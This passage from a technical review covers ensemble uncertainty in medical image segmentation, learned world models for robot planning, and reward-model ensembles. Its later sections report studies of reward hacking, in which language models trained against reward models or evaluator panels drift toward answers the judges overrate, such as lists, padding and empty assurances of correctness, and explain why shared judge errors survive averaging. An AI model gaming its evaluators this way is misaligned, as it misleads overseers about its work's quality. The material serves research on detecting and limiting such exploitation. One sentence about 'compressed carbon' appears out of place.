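The mean error is 100 minus the percentage overlap (the Dice score) with the experts' combined outline. For the next column, Kirscher and colleagues referred the cases with the most disagreement and averaged the error of the remaining cases over every possible share of referrals. Referring cases at random would make this figure equal to the mean error. The last column is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between where the ensemble is uncertain and where the experts differ.

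Kirscher and colleagues recommend seed ensembles for calibration and for finding failures, and fold ensembles for reflecting disagreement among experts. The seed ensemble's calibration advantage is consistent and statistically significant. Its advantage in finding failures is only 0.2 to 0.4 points, is not significant, and may come partly from its slightly better outlines. On the abdominal scans, referring cases by either ensemble's disagreement lowered the error by about 2 points, so having some ranking mattered far more than whether the members differed by seed or by fold.

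Folds matched the experts better on two of the three datasets, by about one point. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that leaving out different examples partly imitates the differences between experts. They treat the effect of the missing data as a separate effect mixed in with epistemic uncertainty, whereas Jain and Bates count it as part of that uncertainty.

Neither seed ensembles nor fold ensembles were consistently better on images from new sources. On retinal photographs from an eye centre absent from the training data, the error after referral was 4.3 points higher with seeds than with folds, although the 95% interval runs from 0.3 points lower to 11.7 points higher. An advantage of 0.2 points on familiar photographs is a poor guide to performance at another clinic.

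*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) is more favourable to randomly initialised networks. It found that artificially degrading brain scans increased disagreement among three networks, while a single network's confidence did not reflect the degradation. The paper does not test this on scans from other hospitals. Most of the segmentation errors were omissions, often in patients with several separate tumours, and disagreement cannot reveal a tumour that all three networks miss.

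### Combining different programs

Members that differ in method as well as seed might share fewer such omissions. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) combined programs that outline the hippocampus. The final ensemble used two neural networks, InnerEye and FastSurfer, and a third program, HippoSeg, which matches a new scan to example brains that experts have outlined. The programs' makers had also used different patients, including people with dementia, autism and epilepsy.

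Averaging the three programs' probabilities gave better overlap with the expert outlines than any single program did, in two groups of dementia patients and one of epilepsy patients. The average was also well calibrated, with a calibration error of about 0.05, though HippoSeg alone was almost as well calibrated. In a separate set of scans, taken while volunteers deliberately nodded their heads, the programs disagreed more on images that radiologists rated unusable than on those rated medium. Disagreement did not differ significantly between medium and good images.

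The study does not include an ensemble of networks trained from different seeds with one program, so it cannot separate the benefit of using different programs from the benefit of averaging. It reports how many failures the disagreement found. An outline counted as a failure if its overlap was below 0.82 or if its boundary was more than 2.5 millimetres off, ignoring the worst 5% of points.

| Signal | Outlines sent for review | Overlap failures found | Boundary failures found |
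|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average | 35% | 91.7% | 88.9% |
| Mutual information | About 26% | 83% | 55.6% |

Variance among the programs caught the same shares of failures as mutual information, so the two signals that measure only disagreement each missed about 44% of the boundary failures. Entropy, which also includes each program's own uncertainty, missed only 11%, partly because it flagged more outlines for review. Well over half of the outlines it flagged were false alarms.

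Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues do not list the failures the programs share, but the missed boundary failures are the most likely candidates. Some may instead have been missed because the researchers combined the disagreement over the whole hippocampus into one number, which can hide a strong disagreement at one end. The experts' definition of the hippocampus could also produce shared errors. For this study they amended a standard protocol to include the fimbria, a neighbouring band of nerve fibres. If all three programs had learned from outlines without the fimbria, they would all leave it out, even if their methods differed.

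The detection rates also depend on having expert outlines from each patient group. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group, using outlines for 30% of its cases. In the epilepsy group of eight patients, that was about five hippocampi. A hospital with a new patient group would need its own outlines to set the threshold, and could also use them to look for errors on which the programs agree.

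## Learned simulators asked about unseen actions

A program that plans a robot's movements creates its own unfamiliar inputs, whereas a hospital meets unfamiliar patients by chance. The program tries out actions in a learned simulator, or world model, which is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Feeding each prediction back in as the new state produces a rollout, which estimates where a series of actions would lead without the robot taking them.

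Ensembles became a usual safeguard for such planning after Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five networks to predict the movements of simulated robots. One robot was the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with 17 numbers describing its state and 6 describing each action. Their planner samples many action sequences, simulates 20 paths for each, split among the five networks, and averages the predicted rewards. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. On the half-cheetah, their method needed an eighth as much data as a leading method without a world model.

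The paper illustrates the idea with networks that agree near two stretches of data and diverge elsewhere, and the survey *World Models* (2026) still describes high disagreement as a sign of extrapolation. But the planner's success is only indirect evidence that disagreement signals extrapolation. The networks in its ensemble trained on different random samples of the data, and a single network that also estimated the noise did better than an ensemble that didn't. The planner also added every trial to the training data, so a plan that exploited an error produced the data needed to correct it.

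### Planning as a search for overestimates

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that planning leaves the training domain because the planner changes the actions only to improve their predicted result, and nothing keeps them close to actions in the data.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans. Of these, 990 stay close to the training data, and the model correctly predicts that the best of them would earn 10. The other ten are unfamiliar and would each earn 5, but the model's predictions for them are off by up to 8 in either direction. If it predicts 13 for one of the ten, the planner picks that plan and earns 5 instead of 10, even though the model is accurate on 99% of the plans.

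Averaging an ensemble reduces the overestimates that depend on the seed, but a plan that every member overvalues keeps its high score. Subtracting the spread of the members' scores from each plan's average, a common precaution, doesn't correct that either.

*Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves that a model's error on a planner's first candidates is at most its error on the training actions plus a term that grows with the mismatch between the two sets of actions. The bound covers only one prediction step, and it no longer applies directly once the planner starts to favour some candidates. Errors can also compound over many steps. An error that grows by 10% per step is about 117 times as large after 50 steps.

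### How well disagreement ranks the errors

A planner needs to know which of its candidates the model predicts badly, and rank correlation measures how well disagreement can tell it. Sort the predictions by spread and again by error, and let d be the difference between a prediction's two ranks. For n predictions without ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when ordering the predictions by spread gives the same order as ordering them by error, about 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If four predictions have spreads of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and errors of 10, 30, 20 and 90, the second and third swap places, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Changing the last error from 90 to 900 leaves the correlation at 0.8, so even a high rank correlation does not make the spread a usable error bar.

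In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) trained ensembles on recordings of simulated robots and tested them on recordings made with other policies (rules for choosing actions). They also trained policies inside the world model, selected some whose predicted reward greatly exceeded their real reward, and replayed each imagined step in the true simulator. This second test measures errors that a policy has exploited.

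| Score | Half-cheetah, other policies | Hopper, other policies | Half-cheetah, exploited errors | Hopper, exploited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, including estimated noise | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The second row measures only disagreement and is almost as good as the first. Exploitation weakened the ranking considerably for the half-cheetah but hardly at all for the hopper, a one-legged robot. These results are still good evidence that disagreement helps with unseen actions when the state is a short list of numbers.

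### Familiar behaviour and random actions

Many newer world models compress each camera image into a list of numbers, called latent features, and predict how those features will change. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five such predictors, trained from different seeds, for a simulated cheetah. All five used the same fixed network to compress the images, so any information it lost was missing from all of them.

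For familiar behaviour, where the cheetah's actions came from a policy for the task, the members' disagreement ranked the errors in their predicted features with a correlation of 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.027 (−0.029 to 0.080), so disagreement was close to useless for ranking the errors.

Random actions change both what the cheetah does next and the positions it has already reached. Vakalis therefore varied the two separately, using four levels of unfamiliarity for the starting context and four for the future actions. The ranking got worse when the starting position was unusual, and also when unusual actions began from an ordinary position. The experiment could not show whether combining the two did extra harm.

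The study also compared the futures, or branches, that followed from one starting point under different actions. The predicted branches were closer together than the real ones. They also moved towards the training data and away from the cheetah's real path.

This could hide an error. Suppose a push to the left moves a robot to −4 and a push to the right moves it to +4, but every member predicts about −1 and +1, with a spread of 0.1. The members agree closely even though each prediction is off by about 3, which is thirty times the spread.

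Another of Vakalis's tests suggests that the five seeds did share an error of this kind. A simple formula, fitted to real images, estimated the cheetah's speed from the latent features. It explained about 39% of the variation in how different actions changed the speed when applied to real images taken after those actions, but between about 0% and 6%, depending on the seed, when applied to the predicted features. All five predictors shrank the effect of the actions towards zero.

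The study does not establish that the pull towards the training data made the members agree. The combined test for such an attractor, which Vakalis had specified in advance, did not confirm it. The contraction also appeared in all five predictors under both kinds of action, including the familiar behaviour where disagreement ranked errors fairly well, so contraction alone cannot explain why the correlation fell from 0.678 to 0.027. The low correlation also does not show that the members agreed more under random actions, because their disagreement may have been higher there on average and still failed to identify the worst predictions.

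### Imagined states that become familiar again

The best evidence for such a pull comes from a different type of image model. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent world model used by the learning system Dreamer on four simulated robots. They trained five extra networks to predict the world model's next latent state and measured how much the networks disagreed over 50-step rollouts.

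From unfamiliar starting points, the ensemble's disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones, even as the predicted body positions moved further from those that the same actions produced in the true simulator. The spread for strongly compressed carbon had also fallen as the error grew. By contrast, when an ensemble predicted the half-cheetah's state directly, its rollout became unstable and its disagreement stayed high.

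Suppose the robot is falling over, but after ten steps the world model predicts that it is running normally. The five networks then agree on the next step because their training data covers normal running well. Their prediction may even be correct for a robot in that state. The error is in the state they received, and disagreement about the next step does not measure it.

This drift can also make plans look better than they are. The Dreamer models overestimated rewards, probably because the familiar states were mostly those of a robot performing well. Berger and colleagues caution that their evidence for the attractor is qualitative. They also chose unfamiliar starting points where the networks disagreed strongly, so the test provides little evidence about starting points where the networks wrongly agreed from the first step.

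### Adding a distance score

One response is to add a score for distance from the training data. This score can be high even when all the members agree. In the linear model trained on the single input (1, 0), every member made the same prediction at (100, 0), but that point is a distance of 99 from the training input.

Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, show how distance can limit the error. In its simplest form, their argument is

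error at x ≤ error at the nearest training input + L × distance to that input

where L is the fastest rate at which the error can change. If the nearest training input has an error of 0.1, L is 2 and the distance is 3, the error is at most 6.1. The difficulty is that L is generally unknown. One can estimate it from pairs of training inputs, but the error may change faster outside the region they cover.

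Distance to the training data also gives a planner a clearer direction back to that data. Suh and colleagues point out that the variance of a small ensemble can have low points far from any data, where the members agree by chance. A planner that adjusts its actions step by step to reduce disagreement can get stuck at one of these points. Reducing a suitably smoothed distance leads it to a training example instead.

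However, a distant input can still be easy to predict. A cart on a level track responds to a push the same way at 50 metres as at 5, so a model that has learned to ignore position will be right at both. If all the training data came from the first 10 metres, a distance score would reject the input at 50. Lu, Ball and colleagues found that successful disagreement scores followed prediction error more closely than they followed distance from the data, and could correctly assign low uncertainty to some distant inputs.

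Vakalis tried to get the benefits of both by averaging a disagreement percentile and a distance score with equal weight. For the five original predictors, this raised the overall rank correlation by 0.024. Vakalis then tested the same formula, without refitting, on three runs each of two other world models.

| World model | Disagreement | Distance | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
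| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

The equally weighted combination of disagreement and distance ranked errors slightly worse than disagreement alone in both cases. This can happen when distance is the weaker guide. Suppose prediction A has a disagreement score of 0.9 and a distance score of 0.1, while B has 0.4 and 0.8. The combined scores are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, which ranks B above A even if A has the larger error. A different weight might have helped, but choosing it requires known errors from the new model.

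The table also limits what we can conclude from the near-zero correlation under random actions. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) claims that existing uncertainty estimates stay low in exactly the situations a model has never experienced, but a correlation of 0.776 is far too high for that to hold generally. However, these correlations pool familiar and unfamiliar situations, so part of the success may come from distinguishing between the two groups, which is easier than ranking errors within the unfamiliar group.

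Measuring distance from the training data along the rollout would probably not have caught the drift in Dreamer, because the imagined states were close to that data even though the robot was somewhere else.

### A gyroscope with a clear warning

*Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer signal. A satellite's gyroscope measures how fast it is turning, but small errors add up to about 30 degrees over a three-hour recording. The paper's network estimates the correction from one second of data (eight readings from the gyroscope and two star trackers). On ordinary recordings, it reduced the average error by about 90%.

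They then added noise, vibration, drift and frozen star-tracker readings at three strengths. The variance among five networks with different seeds rose at each strength, and its values for ordinary and disturbed recordings overlapped little. The networks' own noise estimates also rose, but their values overlapped more.

The paper states that the disturbed data were not used in training, but also that the researchers retrained the ensembles with these disturbances. This makes the result harder to interpret, because if the comparison used the retrained ensembles, the disturbed recordings were not outside their training domain.

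Eight readings contain far less information than an image, but this difference can't fully explain why this ensemble did better than the image models. The five cheetah predictors had the same kind of input under both familiar and random actions, yet only one of the correlations was near zero. Compressing images may still make shared errors more likely.

The kind of disturbance probably matters more. The gyroscope noise doubled in strength at each level. In a linear model, doubling a disturbance in directions absent from the training data doubles the spread it causes, regardless of how the error changes. A random action, by contrast, can stay within its usual range and be unfamiliar only in combination with the cheetah's position. The gyroscope networks also made a single correction, so they never had to predict from their own earlier mistakes.

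The two studies also measured different things. De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues compared variance with the strength of the disturbance, not with the error of the correction. For example, ordinary recordings might have variances of 1 to 4, while four disturbed ones have variances of 11, 12, 13 and 14 and errors of 20, 50, 10 and 40, respectively. Variance would then separate the two groups, but its rank correlation with error among the disturbed recordings would be zero.

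Both findings could therefore be true of the same ensemble. A satellite that can switch to a backup sensor may only need to detect that the first is disturbed, but a planner choosing among unfamiliar actions also needs the ranking. The gyroscope data would allow a direct test of the ranking, because De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues added the disturbances to simulated recordings whose true corrections they already knew.

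## Reward models under optimisation

A planner that searches a learned simulator for good plans tends to find the ones the simulator overrates, and developers run into the same problem when they use a reward model to improve a language model. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. Training the language model to give high-scoring answers also pushes it towards answers the reward model overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes how the score and the true quality usually rise together for a while, after which the quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

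The training data for a reward model come from people who compare two answers to the same prompt. If the network scores the answers r₁ and r₂, training treats the probability that a person prefers the first as

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

and adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. A lead of 2 points, for example, means a probability of 88%. Because only the difference matters, a network could add 10 to all its scores for a prompt and fit the data equally well. This causes trouble for some ensembles. If one member's scores are all 10 points lower than the others', the lowest score always comes from that member. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore add a small penalty that pulls the scores of each pair towards a sum of zero.

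### Two ways to search for high scores

The simplest search is best-of-n. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It usually includes a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the original's. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known ideal solution to this problem:

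new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(score/λ)

Because of the exponential, overrating an answer can sharply lower average quality. Suppose answer A has a true quality of 5 and a score of 5, while answer B has a true quality of 2 and a score of 8. The original model gives each a probability of 50%, so the average quality is 3.5. With λ = 1, training raises B to 95% and lowers the average quality to 2.1. With λ = 3, B rises only to 73% and the average quality is 2.8. A stronger penalty limits the damage, but it would also limit the improvement if the scores were right. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show more generally that the loss from training on an imperfect reward grows with the reward's error and with 1/λ.

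### Three ways to combine the scores

An ensemble of reward models can combine its members' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the spread. The last two are more cautious because they give a lower score when the members disagree. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance, while Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the spread itself.

In the table, all three members overrate B because it is long, while only one member overrates C.

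| Answer | True quality | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 4 | 4.2 |
| B | 2 | 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| C | 2 | 2, 2, 14 | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |

Between A and C, the mean picks C, because one member's score of 14 outweighs the other two. Both cautious rules correctly pick A, but all three rules pick B over A. Increasing the penalty only widens B's lead, since the members disagree more about A. Subtracting five spreads lowers A to 0.9 but B only to 7.6.

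The minimum protects against an overrated answer as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it. So the cautious rules can work well if the faults the search finds depend on the seed.

### When ensembles prevented overoptimisation

Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with ensembles of five reward models. The five started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion weights, replaced human raters. It chose the preferred answer in each training pair, and the researchers treated its scores as the true quality of the answers. In one version of the experiment, they reversed 25% of its choices to imitate disagreement between people.

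In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the minimum and the penalised mean showed no overoptimisation. The plain mean showed it only with reversed labels. All three rules improved final quality over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with reversed labels.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

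The variance among the members helps explain the difference between the rules. With reversed labels, it rose about 2.5-fold when the language model trained against the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Training against the mean had evidently led the language model to answers like C, which some members overrated and others did not.

This is strong evidence that cautious ensembles can remove errors that depend on the seed. It is weaker evidence about the faults of reward models trained on human preferences, because the large model's scores were the truth by definition. If that model overrated long answers, its inflated scores would have counted as correct.

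A more recent comparison was less favourable to ensembles. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained four reward models from different seeds and combined them by the same three rules. They also built a single reward model by copying parts of a network eight times, training the copies together and averaging their weights. A larger reference model generally gave higher scores to policies trained with two of the three versions of this model than to policies trained with any of the ensembles. The averaged model also takes no more computation to run than one ordinary network. But the reward models in this study were weak. On a separate test of helpfulness, the ordinary single network picked the preferred answer 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the ensembles did so about 55% of the time.

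### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained the language network T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each pretrained network five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks included summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant.

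The 25 largest reward models predicted people's choices between new pairs of summaries, from the same source as the training data, with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation between models of only 0.8 percentage points. But when two of these models each chose the best of the same 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed, and only 26% if they didn't.

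Part of the apparent improvement in the chosen summaries depended on the seed. On average, a reward model scored an arbitrary summary at 0.67 and its top-scoring summary at 2.88, a gain of 2.21. Models with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds scored that top summary at 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds scored it at 2.35. About 11% of the gain was therefore lost with other fine-tuning seeds, and about 24% with other pretraining seeds. The remaining 76% could be real improvement, shared error or a mixture, which can't be determined from these scores alone.

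The next table shows how well ensembles of five reward models chose by mean score among 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the same language model, according to a still larger T5 reward model.

| Task | Weights per network | One network | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
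| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Varying the pretraining seed did better in every row, but it takes far more compute. On summaries, a single network with 3 billion weights did about as well as five with 770 million each.

The cautious rules that had helped in Coste and colleagues' study made little difference here. For the largest summary models with different pretraining seeds, the win rate was 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus one spread and 88.3% with the minimum. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller summary models, where Eisenstein and colleagues suggest high variance was a bigger problem. Label noise may similarly have caused more seed-dependent error for the cautious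 rules to remove in the earlier study.

Reinforcement learning pushes the answers further from the original ones than best-of-n does. The table below shows the larger T5 model's average score for the resulting summaries, again for ensembles that used the mean. The penalty weakens from left to right.

| Reward model | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, 770 million weights | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
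| Five fine-tuning seeds, 770 million | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Five pretraining seeds, 770 million | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| One network, 220 million weights | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, 220 million | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Five pretraining seeds, 220 million | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

At 770 million weights, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 made the summaries worse for a single network and for the five fine-tuning seeds, but improved them for the five pretraining seeds. At 220 million, the summaries got worse in all three cases. Varying the pretraining seed therefore allowed more optimisation before quality fell, but did not prevent the fall.

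Even these scores may be too high, because the larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data and could share the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation when they used a different language model, PaLM 2, to compare the answers.

### Faults that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the answers had become unlike anything in the preference data after reinforcement learning. They found five, and the pretraining ensembles prevented none of them.

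About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but the assistant answered in lists roughly 50% of the time after training with the ensemble or with any one of three of its five members. On Reddit posts, training with the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries and of the longest passage copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences.

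In a third task, which rewarded summaries of news articles for factual consistency with the article, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Leaving out numbers avoids numerical errors, so every ensemble member could reward this strategy. The ensembles helped little on this task, and it hardly mattered which seed varied.

These faults had a source that the members shared, as did the shortcuts that nearly every seed learned in language classification. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far away, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, if every member has learned to score 40-word answers above 30-word ones, they may all score an 80-word answer even higher.

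### What a search does to shared error

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove, under what they call mild assumptions, that as more reward models are averaged, the gap between the result of training against their mean and the result of training against the true reward shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. This can only happen if the errors that affect the choice between answers average out.

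Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study the case in which some error remains. Their judges can be reward models or language models that grade answers. For one prompt, they write

judge's score = true quality + judge's offset for the prompt + judge's error on the answer

The offset is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it doesn't affect which one wins. Across the possible answers, the error can again be split into a part c that all judges share and a part u that is independent for each judge. Averaging J judges' scores divides the variance of u by J but leaves c unchanged, and the judges' disagreement doesn't depend on c. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other calculation on the judges' scores can recover the shared error without further assumptions or outside information, because one can add any amount to an answer's true quality and subtract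 it from every judge's error without changing a single score. For example, the scores for B fit a true quality of 8 with no shared error just as well as a true quality of 2 with a shared error of 6.

Their main theorem limits how much best-of-n can exploit the error. If v describes the variance of the judges' average error, then, apart from the average offset,

expected overstatement of the chosen answer ≤ √(2v log n)

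expected loss of quality ≤ 2√(2v log n)

where log is the natural logarithm. The overstatement is the chosen answer's score minus its true quality, and the loss compares it with the best of the n candidates. The first bound holds because the chosen answer's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates. For any positive number t, the expected largest error is at most (log n)/t + tv/2, and the t that minimises this expression gives the bound. The second bound is twice as large because errors can both raise the chosen answer's score and lower the best answer's.

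If the shared and independent parts each have variance 1, then v is 2 for one judge and 1.25 for four, and it approaches 1 as the number of judges grows. The bounds on the overstatement are as follows.

| Candidates | One judge | Four judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 4,096 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The upper limit on overstatement is the same for an unlimited number of judges with 4,096 candidates as for one judge with 64, so searching more candidates can cancel the benefit of adding judges. The actual overstatement may be much smaller than this limit.

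The bounds also depend on the strong assumptions that the judges' scores are on a common scale and that large errors are no more common than v allows, roughly as in a normal distribution. A rare fault can break the second assumption while barely changing the measured variance. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes every judge overrate it by 6. The phrase adds only about 0.004 to the variance of the average error, but v must be at least 1.95 for the theorem to cover it. The phrase would probably turn up in a search through 12,500 answers but not in the few hundred that someone might use to estimate v.

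Afrin and Shihab extend the theorem to searches that adapt to earlier scores, provided the limit on large errors still holds given the search's results so far. They do not claim this for a language model trained against its judges, because training can move the answers towards the region where the limit fails.

### Panels of different models

The experiments used a panel of five judges built on different language models from three families, so the judges differed in much more than their random seed. For each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with known answers, a small language model wrote 32 solutions and the panel chose one.

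At least one of the 32 solutions was right on 44 of the 120 test problems. Selecting by the panel's mean score found a right solution on 12 problems, and selecting by the minimum or the penalised mean found one on 13 each. The single judge that had done best on a separate set of problems found one on 9. The differences between these rules were within chance. The full panel did better than a single judge by 2.8 percentage points when averaged over all five judges, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The panel helped, but it still missed most of the 44 problems where a right solution was available.

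In another test, Afrin and Shihab estimated that averaging four of the judges reduced the error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent judges would. This corresponds to an average correlation of a little over 0.5 between the judges' errors. At that correlation, averaging any number of judges would reduce the error less than averaging two independent ones. With one language model, going from one judge to four reduced the overstatement by a third, from 1.19 to 0.80, but reduced the loss of quality by only a tenth, from 1.80 to 1.62.

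These estimates treat another judge's scores as the true quality, so they can be too high or too low. That judge's independent mistakes look like an error shared by the whole panel, while any mistakes it shares with the panel stay hidden. The choice of reference judge matters a great deal, because two candidates' rankings of answers to open-ended prompts were weakly negatively correlated (−0.21).

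In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested what happens when a language model keeps training against its evaluators. They asked an evaluator whether each solution to a GSM8K problem was correct and used the logarithm of the evaluator's probability of answering "Yes" as the reward. At first, a model with 4 billion weights that used its own current version as the evaluator improved from about 30% accuracy to over 90%, almost matching a model that trained with the true answers.

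As training continued, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the final answer again and again.

They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed copies of three others, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. Because they averaged logarithms, one confident "No" should have lowered the reward considerably. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 31%, while the plain average would be 75%. Rentschler and Roberts report that the model had found patterns that most of the evaluators scored highly, even though they were different models.

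Showing the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the problems worked much better. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training, and with 1% it declined only slightly.
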